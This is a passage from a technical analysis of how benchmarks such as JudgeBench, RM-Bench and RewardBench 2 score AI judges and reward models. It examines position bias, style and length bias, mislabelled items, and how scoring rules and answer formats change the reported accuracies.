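The paper's counts of how often each judge picked each position also show which position the judges favored when they contradicted themselves. A judge that is consistent on a pair picks each position once, so any imbalance comes from the contradictory pairs. The 8B judge picked the first response 346 times and the second 354 times, so it must have picked the first position twice on 31 pairs and the second twice on 35, which is almost no overall bias. The 70B judge contradicted itself about as often but clearly favored the first position. It picked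 the first response 390 times and the second 310 times, so it must have picked the first position twice on 52 pairs and the second twice on 12.

A common test for position bias compares accuracy when the correct response comes first with accuracy when it comes second. The gap would be 11.4 points for the 70B judge and only 1.1 for the 8B judge, although order changes nearly a fifth of each judge's verdicts. Pairs where a judge picks the first response in both orders cancel out pairs where it picks the second in both, so the gap is a lower limit on the share of pairs that order affects.

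JudgeLM-7B is harder to rescore because it declared 72 ties, and the paper doesn't define "inconsistent" for pairs with a tie. It scored 25.14% and was inconsistent on 59.71% of pairs. These figures suggest that it was right on 88 pairs and, by subtraction, wrong on no more than 53, which would make it right more often than wrong despite its "below random" score.

The "inconsistent" label covers more than contradictory picks. PandaLM was inconsistent on 102 pairs. If these were all contradictions, they would account for 204 picks, but PandaLM made only 159, so some of the pairs must include a tie or an unreadable verdict.

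Suppose that a pick in one order and a tie in the other counts as inconsistent, and that JudgeLM-7B called a tie in both orders on *d* pairs. Its other 72 − 2*d* ties each belong to a pair with one pick. Subtracting those pairs from the 209 inconsistent ones leaves 137 + 2*d* true contradictions. Subtracting these contradictions, the *d* double ties and the 88 correct pairs from the total of 350 leaves 125 − 3*d* wrong pairs. On this reading, JudgeLM-7B was right more often than wrong only if it tied in both orders on at least 13 pairs. The published figures are not enough to determine whether it did.

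They do settle the question for Auto-J, another fine-tuned judge that Tan and colleagues place below random. It scored 36.57%, was inconsistent on 43.71% of pairs, and declared only 33 ties. The same calculation gives 128 right pairs and at most 102 wrong ones. If each tie counts as half a point, its order-averaged accuracy is at least 51%, however the paper counted inconsistency.

Mistral-7B is an extreme case. Tan and colleagues tested it with the plain prompt because Prometheus2-7b is built on it. It picked the first response in 624 of 700 trials and scored 7.43%. It must have picked the first response in both orders for at least 274 pairs, which fail automatically. A guesser that picked the first response equally often would score about 9.7%. Assuming every answer was readable, Mistral-7B's order-averaged accuracy was between 46.6% and 53.7%. Under both rules, Mistral-7B looks like a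 judge with little or no knowledge, although 7.43% on its own could suggest that it systematically prefers wrong answers.

With the Arena-Hard prompt, the same model's score was nearly the same, at 6.57%, but it failed in a different way, by declaring 618 ties.

### Is an order-dependent verdict worth anything?

An application that queries a judge once per pair can't tell which verdicts would flip if the responses were swapped. Querying in both orders identifies those pairs but leaves the application without a verdict on them. The case for strict scoring is that, either way, position-consistent accuracy measures how often the application gets a correct answer that doesn't depend on the order of the responses.

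Jiang and colleagues found a case in which averaging over both orders hid a weakness that showed up in a stricter test. Two 14-billion-parameter models, AceReason-Nemotron and Qwen3, had almost the same order-averaged accuracy on pairs of programs, at 72.90% and 72.40%. The stricter test sampled five solutions to each problem and required the judge to prefer a correct one to every incorrect one. AceReason-Nemotron scored 29.85% and Qwen3 37.23% on solutions by Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 61.10% and 65.22% on solutions by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Jiang and colleagues attribute AceReason-Nemotron's larger drop to its position bias, since one mistake caused by the order is enough to fail the whole set.

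However, Brocai and Becker (2026) argue in *Pair Difficulty Matters* that benchmarks make too much of contradictory verdicts. When a judge's verdict flips because the order is swapped, averaging the two verdicts gives a tie, which is a sensible result for two texts of nearly equal quality. They had six small models compare school texts for readability and student essays for quality, with each pair shown in both orders, and used the results to rank the texts. Most flips occurred between texts that people had rated similarly.

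Gemma-3-4B gave the same verdict in both orders on only 22% of the readability pairs, while GPT-5.4-nano did so on 78%. Yet their rankings matched the human ranking about equally well, with correlations of 0.676 and 0.691. Gemma's verdicts on very different texts contained enough information to rank the texts, and its contradictory verdicts on similar texts mostly cancelled out.

Across the six models and two sets of texts, overall consistency had a correlation of 0.559 with ranking quality, which was not statistically significant with 12 data points. The correlation was much stronger, at 0.897, for consistency on the quarter of pairs with the largest quality gaps. Inconsistency is a more serious problem when one essay is clearly better than the other than when both are average.

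The argument applies less well to JudgeBench. Brocai and Becker's texts vary gradually in quality, so two of them can be almost equal. A JudgeBench pair has one correct and one incorrect answer, however similar they look, and a judge whose choice changes with the order has missed the error. Brocai and Becker expect their point to matter less where answers are objectively right or wrong and the candidates differ clearly in skill. Still, missing an error is different from preferring the wrong answer in both orders, and JudgeBench's score treats the two alike.

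Consistency is also weak evidence that a judge's preferences are right. In Han and Kim's study, Claude Opus 5.5 was the most consistent of the five judges, giving the same verdict in both orders on 89.4% of battles. Its ranking of nine systems had a correlation of 0.667 with the ranking from human votes. Claude Haiku 4.5 was consistent on only 83.0% of battles, but its ranking had a correlation of 0.889. GPT-6 Luna was last on both measures, at 78.5% and 0.167. With only five judges, these results show only that the most consistent judge need not be the closest to human opinion. The votes record users' preferences, so Haiku's higher correlation doesn't show that it is more often correct.

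A third approach is to estimate the bias and correct for it. *BayesJudge* (2026) examined 908 comparisons of summaries in which order affected Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts. Haiku favoured the second position in 794 of them and the first in only one. If a judge leans that heavily towards the second position when in doubt, a verdict for the first response is strong evidence for that response, even without a second run. *DIAL* (2026) similarly estimates judges' order effects separately from their agreement with human preferences. Such corrections need enough comparisons to estimate the bias, and they help less when a judge's flips go in both directions, as the Skywork 8B judge's do.

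Researchers who have verdicts from both orders can also publish more than one score without running the judge again. *JudgePanel* (2026) reports ordinary accuracy alongside "stable accuracy", which requires the judge to be right in both orders. *ParaPairAudioBench* (2026), a benchmark for judges of speech recordings, reports accuracy in each position, consistency, and the share of verdicts that are both consistent and correct. The choice of rule did not change its ranking of judges, even though one judge's accuracy differed by 29.4 points between positions. Rankings are most likely to change when judges have similar accuracy but different consistency, or when a benchmark compares AI judges with reward models.

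### How often order changes the verdict

The most systematic measurements come from Sage, a test that needs no human labels. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 650 questions with six answers each, then had judges compare all 15 pairs of answers to each question in both orders. In the easy version, the six answers come from models of very different ability. In the hard version, all six come from Gemini 2.5 Flash, much as both responses in a JudgeBench pair come from one model. Sage counts a pair as inconsistent whenever the two verdicts don't match, even if one is a tie.

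Every judge was much less consistent on the hard version. Gemini 2.5 Pro's inconsistency rate rose from 7.2% to 25.0%, GPT-5-Chat's from 14.3% to 43.6%, and Llama-3.1-8B's from 22.1% to 57.3%. The paper's abstract says both Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 fail on nearly a quarter of difficult cases, but its results support that only for Gemini. The judges ran at their default settings, so some inconsistency comes from random variation between runs rather than from order.

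Feng and colleagues also tested 20 graduate students on a sample of 50 questions. Different students judged the two orders of each pair, and their verdicts differed on 14.5% of easy pairs and 33.2% of hard ones. These rates include ordinary disagreement between people, so they don't measure any one person's position bias.

Across 13 models, inconsistency on Sage had a correlation of 0.89 with the error rate on questions from RewardBench 2. This gives some support to strict scoring, because judges that contradict themselves also tend to make more mistakes. But the models range from Llama-3.1-8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a correlation across such a wide range is weak evidence about how two judges of similar strength compare.

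Feng and colleagues tested two ways to make judges more consistent. Having a judge write its criteria once for each question, then apply them to every pair, cut inconsistency by 16.1%. Debate between several copies of a model had mixed effects on hard pairs. With ChatEval, a debate system, inconsistency rose from 38.6% to 65.1% for one Qwen3 model and fell from 64.9% to 51.8% for a larger one. On JudgeBench, a version of ChatEval built on GPT-4o scored 34.00%, compared with 50.86% for GPT-4o with the plain prompt. Contradictions may explain part of that gap, though Tan and colleagues don't report a contradiction rate for either.

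Inconsistency rates from 2026 vary widely with the model and the material. Where a source reports consistency, the table converts it to inconsistency. The definitions differ slightly, mainly in how they treat ties.

| Judge | Material | Share of verdicts that order changed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Chatbot Arena battles | 10.6% | Han and Kim |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Chatbot Arena battles | 12.4% | Han and Kim |
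| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Chatbot Arena battles | 14.2% | Han and Kim |
| GPT-6 Luna | Chatbot Arena battles | 21.5% | Han and Kim |
| GPT-5.4-mini | School texts | 20% | Brocai and Becker |
| Gemma-3-4B | School texts | 78% | Brocai and Becker |
| Qwen3-8B | Reward model benchmarks | 21.9% | Nandakishore |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-8B | Reward model benchmarks | 0.2% | Nandakishore |

A judge's rate of changed preferences on one kind of material doesn't reliably predict its rate on another. In *CodeHOI* (2026), four current models compared computer-generated scenes of hands handling objects, and reversing the order changed between 11.7% and 20.0% of their preferences. Claude Opus 5.5 changed 20.0%, nearly twice its rate on Chatbot Arena battles, although the test used only 20 generation tasks. Judges' rankings seem to carry over better than their rates. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) ranked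 judges by robustness to order on six benchmarks, including JudgeBench, and found an average correlation of 0.87 between the rankings.

In the 2025 version of CodeJudgeBench, moving the correct response from one position to the other changed accuracy by up to 14 points. Verdicts that became correct offset verdicts that became wrong, so where the change was largest, order must have affected at least 14% of pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet favoured the second position in all three kinds of coding task, but Qwen3-32B did better with the correct response first when judging new programs and second when judging repairs. Correcting for a single overall bias would not work for Qwen3-32B.

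### Rewording the instructions

Incidental features of a prompt other than order, such as its wording, can also change a verdict. *JudgeSense* measures the effect of wording separately from a judge's ordinary variation between runs. The judge answers each item twice under one instruction and twice under another that asks for the same decision in different words. The effect of rewording is the rate at which the judge's answers agree under identical instructions minus the rate at which they agree across the two wordings.

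Across 25 judges, rewording reduced agreement by an average of 18.1 percentage points when judges rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5. The drop was 5.7 points when they decided whether a statement was accurate, 4.5 when they chose between two responses, and 3.4 when they chose between two passages. These averages exclude judges that agreed with themselves on fewer than 90% of repeats in a given task. After adjusting for several judges coming from the same vendors, only the coherence and accuracy results clearly exceeded the benchmark's two-point threshold for a meaningful effect.

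Choosing between two options therefore seems less sensitive to wording than rating on a scale. For pairs, the wording effect is also smaller than most of the order effects above, though the studies used different items and judges. Showing a pair in both orders does not control for wording. A judge can be right in both orders under one instruction but change its choice with the order under another, so a position-consistent score is still specific to one prompt.

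The published conference version of *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds tests on responses with renamed variables and misleading comments. All 26 judges were significantly unstable under these changes and under reordering.

### Reading recent JudgeBench scores

Papers from 2026 that use JudgeBench don't all score it the same way. *Judging the Justification* (2026) reports position-consistent accuracy. *JudgePanel* reports plain accuracy in its main results and stable accuracy separately. Nandakishore says the study uses each benchmark's official rule, but the score of its always-first baseline fits order-averaged accuracy instead.

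| Grader | JudgeBench score | How the researchers scored it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 80.86% | JudgeBench's two-order rule | Tan and colleagues |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-8B | 76.4% | Separate score for each response | Nandakishore |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.14% | JudgeBench's two-order rule | Tan and colleagues |
| Qwen3-32B | 61.5% | One verdict per pair | Nandakishore |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.1% | Apparently the average of both orders | Nandakishore |

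The Qwen3 scores can't be compared fairly with GPT-4o's lower 56.57%, because GPT-4o was scored under the stricter rule. Across Nandakishore's benchmarks, swapping the responses changed 21.88% of Qwen3-8B's decisions. If the rate was the same on JudgeBench, Qwen3-8B's position-consistent accuracy there would be about 50%. The accuracy could well be lower, since hard pairs usually produce more contradictions.

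Reward models are easier to compare across papers because the order rule barely affects their scores. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model scored 62.29% in Tan and colleagues' tests, and its successor of the same size scored 76.4% in October 2026. The two scores don't cover exactly the same pairs, because Nandakishore held back 30% of the items to calibrate the judges' confidence, but this difference is unlikely to explain a 14-point rise.

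JudgeBench still separates judges widely. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges and found that their chance-corrected agreement with the correct labels spanned 60.4 points on JudgeBench, compared with 13.5 on MT-Bench, an older test based on human preferences. JudgeBench's coding section has less room to separate strong judges. It has only 42 pairs, and o3-mini at its highest setting got all of them right under the two-order rule. Jiang and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was also nearly perfect on the coding problems, which is one reason they built a harder set, where it scored 82.12% averaged over both orders.

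## Testing whether a judge prefers style to substance

A judge that gives the same verdict in both orders may still prefer an answer just because it is longer. RM-Bench tests for this by varying the style of the correct and incorrect responses independently, so that style sometimes favors the correct response and sometimes the incorrect one.

### Nine comparisons from six scores

For each prompt, a reward model scores the concise, detailed and Markdown versions of the correct and the incorrect response, and those six scores are enough to make all nine comparisons. Liu and colleagues arrange the results in a three-by-three matrix, with a row for each style of the correct response and a column for each style of the incorrect one. This example matrix shows the share of comparisons that an invented reward model gets right.

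| Correct response | Wrong response is concise | Wrong response is detailed | Wrong response has Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 72% | 30% | 18% |
| Detailed | 92% | 75% | 48% |
| Markdown | 97% | 84% | 78% |

This model's easy accuracy is the average of the three cells below the diagonal, (92 + 97 + 84)/3 = 91%. Its normal accuracy is the average along the diagonal, (72 + 75 + 78)/3 = 75%, and its hard accuracy is the average above it, (30 + 18 + 48)/3 = 32%. All nine cells average 66%.

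The cells also separate a preference for length from a preference for Markdown, which the averages combine. When comparing concise and detailed text, this model is right 92% of the time if the correct response is the long one and 30% if it is the short one, which is a strong preference for length. When comparing detailed text with and without Markdown, it is right 84% of the time if the correct response uses Markdown and 48% if it doesn't, so formatting affects it less. The results tables in the RM-Bench paper give only the averages.

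The overall score weights the four domains equally, so the 129 chat prompts together count as much as the 529 maths prompts. Within safety, the published figures match a plain average of the scores on harmful and harmless prompts, whereas Wang and colleagues report that the official scoring code weights the two scores by number of prompts. The difference is small for most models, but for one that does well on harmless prompts and badly on harmful ones, weighting by number of prompts would lower the safety score from 62.3% to 54.3% and the overall average by two points.

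### Why a score of 30% is not guessing

Guessing gives about 50% in every cell. A judge that scores well below 50% on hard pairs must be reacting to something that distinguishes the wrong responses from the right ones, and RM-Bench constructs those pairs so that style distinguishes them. The style-only judge described earlier is the extreme case, scoring 100% on easy pairs, 50% on normal ones and 0% on hard ones.

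Most reward models also know something about correctness, and a simple model shows how the two combine. Suppose the correct response's lead in quality varies from pair to pair, following a normal distribution with mean *d* and standard deviation 1, and the response with the richer style gets a bonus *b*. Then

$$\text{easy}=\Phi(d+b),\qquad \text{normal}=\Phi(d),\qquad \text{hard}=\Phi(d-b)$$

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *z*. The same bonus raises the easy score and lowers the hard one. Hard accuracy drops below 50% when *b* is larger than *d*, meaning that the judge values style more than it values the average lead in quality.

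With *d* = 0.4 and *b* = 0.9, the formulas give 90%, 66% and 31%. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the top reward model in the 2024 paper, has similar maths scores of 87.6%, 65.9% and 28.4%. It can tell right from wrong maths moderately well when the answers have the same style, but when the styles differ, its choice usually follows style.

The same model scored 46.6% on hard pairs across all four domains, which Liu and colleagues describe as worse than random guessing. That figure is the average of about 93% in safety, 34% in chat, 28% in maths and 31% in code. Outside safety, the model chose the richer-looking wrong response more than two times out of three on average. Safety pairs are easier because one response refuses and the other complies, a difference that few reward models fail to detect.

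Some models favor style more strongly. In chat, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 scored 93.3% on easy pairs, 72.1% on normal ones and 18.6% on hard ones. Those percentages correspond to 512, 396 and 102 correct out of 549, which implies 183 chat prompts rather than 129. The published chat scores therefore seem to come from an earlier, larger version of the data.

### The 2024 leaderboard

Liu and colleagues list 36 models in their full results. Only one scored below 50% on normal pairs, but 26 did on hard pairs. The table shows seven of them, and its last column gives the gap between easy and hard accuracy in percentage points.

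| Model | Rank on average | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average | Easy minus hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 70.1% | 42.4 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 2 | 84.0% | 73.2% | 53.0% | 70.0% | 31.0 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 3 | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% | 69.5% | 24.9 |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 13 | 90.7% | 69.7% | 34.5% | 64.9% | 56.2 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 14 | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 64.8% | −11.9 |
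| Tulu 2.5 13B, DPO on HH-RLHF | 21 | 53.6% | 63.0% | 69.6% | 62.1% | −16.0 |
| Tulu 2.5 13B reward model, Chatbot Arena data | 35 | 87.0% | 54.2% | 15.5% | 52.2% | 71.5 |

Skywork's model had the highest average score but ranked tenth among the top twenty models on hard pairs. SOLAR-10.7B ranked first of the twenty on hard pairs and last on easy pairs, while BTRM ranked nineteenth on hard pairs. SOLAR and BTRM have almost the same average score and are only two points apart on normal pairs, but BTRM strongly favours rich style and SOLAR mildly favours plain style.

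SOLAR's hard score comes partly from detecting factual errors and partly from preferring shorter, plainer answers. It clearly detects errors in chat, where it scored 72.9% on easy pairs, 82.7% on normal and 80.3% on hard, the best chat average of any model in the paper. In maths, it scored 44.5% on easy pairs and 52.3% on normal pairs, where matched styles left it barely better than guessing. Its 60.0% on hard maths pairs comes from its style preference.

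Other models show the same thing more starkly in maths.

| Model, maths pairs only | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 87.6% | 65.9% | 28.4% |
| InternLM2-20B reward model | 64.9% | 68.2% | 67.4% |
| Tulu 2.5 13B reward model, Nectar data | 32.1% | 47.8% | 63.6% |
| Tulu 2.5 13B reward model, Chatbot Arena data | 88.1% | 50.9% | 13.9% |

The InternLM2 and Nectar models are less than four points apart on hard pairs. InternLM2's score hardly changes with style, so it reflects some ability to judge maths. The Nectar model's results show no evidence of that ability. It picks the plainer response about two times in three, which raises its accuracy on hard pairs and lowers it by the same amount on easy ones. On hard accuracy alone, it would rank 35 points above Skywork's model.

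The training data alone does not determine which style a model prefers. Two of the Tulu models were trained on the same HH-RLHF preference pairs, one as an ordinary reward model and the other as a language model using direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO needs no separate reward model, because a response can be scored by how much more probable training has made it. The reward model scores 19.5 points higher on the easy test than on the hard one, while the DPO model scores 16 points lower. When both kinds of model are trained on the Nectar data instead, the DPO model prefers rich style far more strongly than the reward model does.

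Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on four datasets, and DPO had the higher average accuracy on each. DPO also led on normal pairs on all four, by 1.6 to 8.8 points, so its advantage isn't only due to stylistic preference.

### Reading normal accuracy with the gap

Normal accuracy and the gap between easy and hard accuracy summarize most of what the three accuracies can show. Normal accuracy measures whether a judge can tell right answers from wrong ones when style gives little help. The gap, easy accuracy minus hard accuracy, shows which style the judge prefers. A large positive gap means it prefers long, formatted answers, and a negative gap means it prefers brief ones.

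An experiment by Wang and colleagues shows why both matter. They trained a reward model on Skywork's preference data and estimated how each training pair affected its accuracy on RM-Bench's easy, normal and hard pairs. They then reweighted the training pairs to reduce style bias and retrained the model. Hard accuracy rose 14.2 points, from 42.4% to 56.6%, while easy accuracy fell 14.0 points, normal accuracy 1.5 and the overall average 0.4. The new model was less biased but no better at recognising correct answers. Its RM-Bench scores are also not a test on unseen data, because the weights were derived from RM-Bench.

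The effect of retraining varied by domain. In chat, it almost eliminated the gap between easy and hard accuracy, which went from 90.5% and 29.9% to 65.5% and 65.9%, while normal accuracy rose slightly. On the harmless safety prompts, it raised hard accuracy from 74.9% to 89.1% but lowered normal accuracy from 92.2% to 75.4% and easy accuracy from 96.3% to 52.2%, losses that the hard score alone would not show. The correct response to these prompts is a full answer and the wrong one is a refusal, so a model that learns to penalise long responses starts to favour refusals.

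Other remedies show the same trade-off. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) found that existing corrections for length bias consistently raised accuracy on hard pairs and lowered it on easy ones. Its own method, which intervenes on individual neurons, mostly avoided the loss on easy pairs.

Some reward models have a penalty for verbosity built in. Multi-objective reward models rate attributes such as correctness, helpfulness and verbosity separately, then combine the ratings in a weighted sum. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) argues that a negative weight on verbosity makes a correct response lose points on easy pairs, where it is the longer one. On normal pairs, where both responses have the same style, the verbosity ratings should cancel, but they vary enough to add noise. Nemotron-340B fits this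 account, with the highest hard score and the lowest easy score of the nine models in that comparison. ArmoRM, the other multi-objective model, fits it less well, because its easy score of 82.5% is slightly higher than one single-objective model's.

Researchers may want a separate score for hard accuracy because Liu and colleagues link it to less style bias in language models trained with reward models. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses only the hard part of RM-Bench, together with a new test drawn from 140,000 human preferences on an Arena platform. The new test selects pairs in which people preferred the shorter or less heavily formatted response. Its responses are natural rather than artificially rewritten, but a judge that simply prefers shorter responses could score very well on both tests. *RightDiff* (2026) reports RM-Bench scores by domain but averages them over the difficulty levels, so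 the effects of a preference for style largely cancel out and the preference is hard to detect.

The gap shrinks as a judge becomes more knowledgeable, even if its preference for style stays the same. In the simple model above, a style bonus of 0.9 produces a gap of 59 points when *d* is 0.4. If *d* rises to 2, the same bonus gives 99.8% on easy pairs and 86.4% on hard ones, a gap of only 13 points, because the judge's ability to recognize quality now outweighs its preference for style. Gaps are therefore most informative when comparing judges with similar normal accuracy.

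### Does restyling leave the content alone?

RM-Bench attributes the difference between easy and hard accuracy to style, which assumes that the three versions of a response have the same content. The average token counts of the correct responses make this doubtful in some domains.

| Domain | Concise | Detailed | Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 40 | 351 | 423 |
| Safety | 25 | 172 | 385 |
| Maths | 319 | 500 | 720 |
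| Code | 503 | 628 | 664 |

A 40-token summary of a 351-token chat answer can keep the main fact but must drop most of the explanation. In Liu and colleagues' example about Schrödinger's cat, the concise version is a single sentence, while the Markdown version also describes the sealed box, the radioactive atom, the Geiger counter and the poison. A hard pair may therefore consist of a short, accurate answer and a much more informative one that contains an error.

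GPT-4o probably removed content as well as Markdown when it made the plain-text versions. The code answers shrank by 5% but the safety answers shrank by 55%, far more than removing asterisks and heading marks could account for.

A May 2026 audit, Land and Bikel's *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, gives direct evidence of a problem. It collected the verdicts of 114 models on seven benchmarks, including RM-Bench. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, fits a curve to each question showing how the chance of a correct answer changes with the test-taker's ability. Land and Bikel fitted two curves to each benchmark item, one in which the strongest models end up agreeing with the benchmark's label and one in which they end up rejecting it. If the second curve fits better, the label is suspect.

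The method flagged 32% of hard chat pairs, compared with 13% of normal and 15% of easy ones. At each difficulty level, it flagged 10–12% of code pairs, 5–6% of safety pairs and no more than 3% of maths pairs. GPT-5.4, which reviewed the items using several strong models' judgments, classified 81% of flagged items across all the benchmarks as mislabelled or a matter of opinion, compared with only 3% of the others.

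The normal and hard chat pairs use the same prompts and the same underlying answers, so the jump from 13% to 32% must come from how the styles are paired, not from factual mistakes in the labels. Land and Bikel conclude that an answer forced to be concise can be so much less detailed than the other answer that its brevity outweighs the error planted in the other.

Another possible explanation is that strong models, including GPT-5.4, share a preference for long answers. Land and Bikel acknowledge that they can't rule out biases common to their whole panel. The maths results are some evidence against this explanation, because the wrong response is also longer in hard maths pairs and the strongest models rarely disagree with those labels. But maths answers differ less in length, and length is less likely to outweigh a wrong final answer. Human judgments of the flagged pairs would help to decide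 between the explanations. The annotators for RM-Bench's chat section checked whether responses were factually correct, not which one was better overall.

A judge that rejected every flagged label and accepted all the others would score only about 70% on hard chat, and some of the judgments counted as errors might be sound.

### Other ways to rewrite the input

RM-Bench covers only two style features, length and Markdown. It doesn't test for two others that Liu and colleagues note: one Tulu reward model strongly prefers responses with bare code and no explanation, and models may also respond to stock phrases such as "think step by step".

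Wu and colleagues test more broadly with reWordBench, which rewrites existing benchmark items in ways that should not change which response is better. Accuracy dropped substantially even after small changes, and in some cases it fell significantly below chance. As with hard accuracy, a result below chance means that the rewriting pushed the reward model toward the wrong response. If the rewriting had only made the model's choices more random, accuracy would have been near 50%.

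Wu and colleagues also trained reward models to give similar scores to paraphrases of the same text. This made the models more robust to other kinds of rewriting, and roughly halved the drop in performance caused by rewriting on the Chat Hard section of the first RewardBench. The benefit seems to extend beyond the benchmark, since language models aligned with these reward models produced outputs that won up to 59% of comparisons against those from models aligned with a standard reward model.

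Accuracy doesn't change when a rewrite weakens a correct preference without reversing it. If the correct response's lead in reward falls from 2 to 0.5, the model's confidence under the Bradley-Terry formula drops from 88% to 62%, but both count as a success. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tests for this loss by taking the difference between the model's confidence in the correct response before and after a change, for each pair. It measures how serious the loss is with an effect size, the mean difference divided by its standard deviation.

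To test whether chance could explain the loss, Reward Auditor flips the signs of the differences at random many times and counts how often the result is at least as extreme as the real one. A model fails only if the loss is statistically significant and larger than a tolerance set in advance. Reward Auditor covers ten kinds of change, from extra spaces around punctuation in the user's prompt to restyled responses, and corrects for the false alarms expected from running so many tests.

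This approach can detect a weakness before it reduces accuracy, but it also depends on the size of a model's scores. When a reward model's typical lead is 10, its confidence is above 99.99%, and halving the lead lowers that confidence by less than one percentage point.

### Scores since 2024

RM-Bench scores have risen sharply. In the benchmark's code repository, Liu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model acting as judge, scored 85.28% overall and 80.24% on hard pairs. Its easy and normal scores therefore average 87.8%, less than eight points above its hard score. It scored highest in maths, at 93.59%, and lowest in code, at 72.66%.

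*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports even higher scores from reward models with at most 8 billion parameters. Skywork's researchers trained them on 26 million preference pairs that people and language models had selected from a pool of 40 million. An experimental version, marked "40M" in the table, also learned from discarded pairs with their labels reversed.

| Judge | Source | Average | Easy | Normal | Hard |
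|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 8B, 40M | *Skywork-Reward-V2* | 96.0% | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 8B | *Skywork-Reward-V2* | 92.8% | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Liu and colleagues | 85.3% | Not given | Not given | 80.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | *Skywork-Reward-V2* | 82.6% | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | *Skywork-Reward-V2* | 75.4% | 92.1% | 80.0% | 54.0% |
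| Gemma 2 9B, standard training | Wang and colleagues | 66.9% | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% |

The gap between easy and hard accuracy shrank from 42 points in Skywork's 2024 model to 4 in the 40M version. Much of that comes from better recognition of correct answers, since normal accuracy rose from 74.7% to 96.9%. Under the simple model above, the style bonus also fell by about two thirds. The last row, from September 2026, shows that ordinary training on an older preference dataset still produces the bias seen in 2024.

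The highest scores may also partly reflect the benchmark's own labels. Land and Bikel found that Skywork's V2 Llama 8B model agreed with the flagged labels in preference benchmarks 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar reward models. They suggest that its training data may overlap with the benchmarks, or that its developers tuned it too closely to them. They can't test either idea without access to the data, and a model might follow the same rules as a benchmark for other reasons.

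The 40M version's 93.5% on hard pairs raises the same doubt. Chat makes up a quarter of that score, so even with perfect results in the other domains, the model must have scored at least 74% on hard chat pairs. A judge that rejected all the flagged labels could not score that high.

Scores for older models also vary between papers. *Skywork-Reward-V2* lists InternLM2-20B at 62.8% on hard pairs, whereas Liu and colleagues list it at 50.7%. The smaller chat set and the different averaging of safety scores could explain at most about four points of this twelve-point gap.

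## Picking the best of four responses

RM-Bench scores its nine comparisons separately, so a reward model that wins six of them gets credit for six. Outside the Ties domain, RewardBench 2 gives a single pass or fail for each set of four responses, so a model that scores the correct response above two wrong ones but slightly below the third gets no credit.

Malik and colleagues average the six domain scores without weighting them by size, so each of the 102 prompts in Ties counts almost five times as much as each of the 495 in Focus. In their results, Gemini 2.5 Pro averages 79.5%, just ahead of Skywork's V2 reward model built on Qwen3-8B, at 78.4%. Weighting by number of prompts would reverse their order, with Gemini at 80.4% and Skywork's model at 84.4%, because Skywork's model does best in the large Focus and Safety domains.

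Malik and colleagues give two reasons for lowering the random baseline from 50% to 25%. The change leaves more room for improvement above the baseline, and it makes scores more robust in hard domains, where a model might do little better than guessing. Whether the format has either benefit depends on how accuracy on pairs translates into accuracy on sets of four.

### From pairs to sets of four

The Bradley-Terry formula extends naturally to several responses. The probability of choosing one of them is *e* raised to its score, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all the responses. Suppose the correct response leads each of its three rivals by the same amount and beats any one of them with probability *p*. Its odds against a single rival are *o* = *p*/(1−*p*), and against three rivals

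$$\text{best-of-four accuracy}=\frac{o}{o+3}=\frac{p}{3-2p}$$

Random guessing is right 50% of the time when choosing between two responses, but only 25% of the time when choosing among four. Better graders also score lower with four. If the odds of preferring the best response to each alternative stay the same, a grader with 75% accuracy on pairs (odds of three to one) scores 50%, and one with 90% scores 75%. A grader can therefore lose 15 to 25 points without getting any worse at judging.

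Malik and colleagues report scores on both versions of RewardBench for 17 reward models they trained. The table applies the formula to eight of them. In the first column, "Tulu data" means the Tulu preference dataset alone, and "both datasets" means the Tulu and Skywork preference datasets. Some of the reward models started from Tulu 8B SFT or Tulu 8B RL, which are an earlier and a later version of the same language model.

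| Reward model | First RewardBench | Predicted for four | RewardBench 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B Instruct, Tulu data | 89.3% | 73.6% | 69.5% | −4.1 |
| Llama 8B Instruct, both datasets | 88.9% | 72.7% | 72.6% | −0.1 |
| Tulu 8B SFT, both datasets | 85.9% | 67.0% | 68.0% | +1.0 |
| Tulu 8B RL, both datasets | 83.7% | 63.1% | 68.5% | +5.4 |
| Tulu 8B SFT, Tulu data, three passes | 77.0% | 52.7% | 49.8% | −2.9 |
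| Weak control A | 67.9% | 41.4% | 41.4% | 0.0 |
| Weak control B | 54.2% | 28.3% | 22.1% | −6.2 |
| Weak control C | 21.9% | 8.5% | 6.1% | −2.4 |

The formula's largest error across the 17 models is 6.2 points. On average, the models scored 76.8% on the first version and 56.6% on the second. The formula predicts 56.0% for the second. The change of format alone could explain the whole 20-point drop that Malik and colleagues present as evidence of a harder benchmark.

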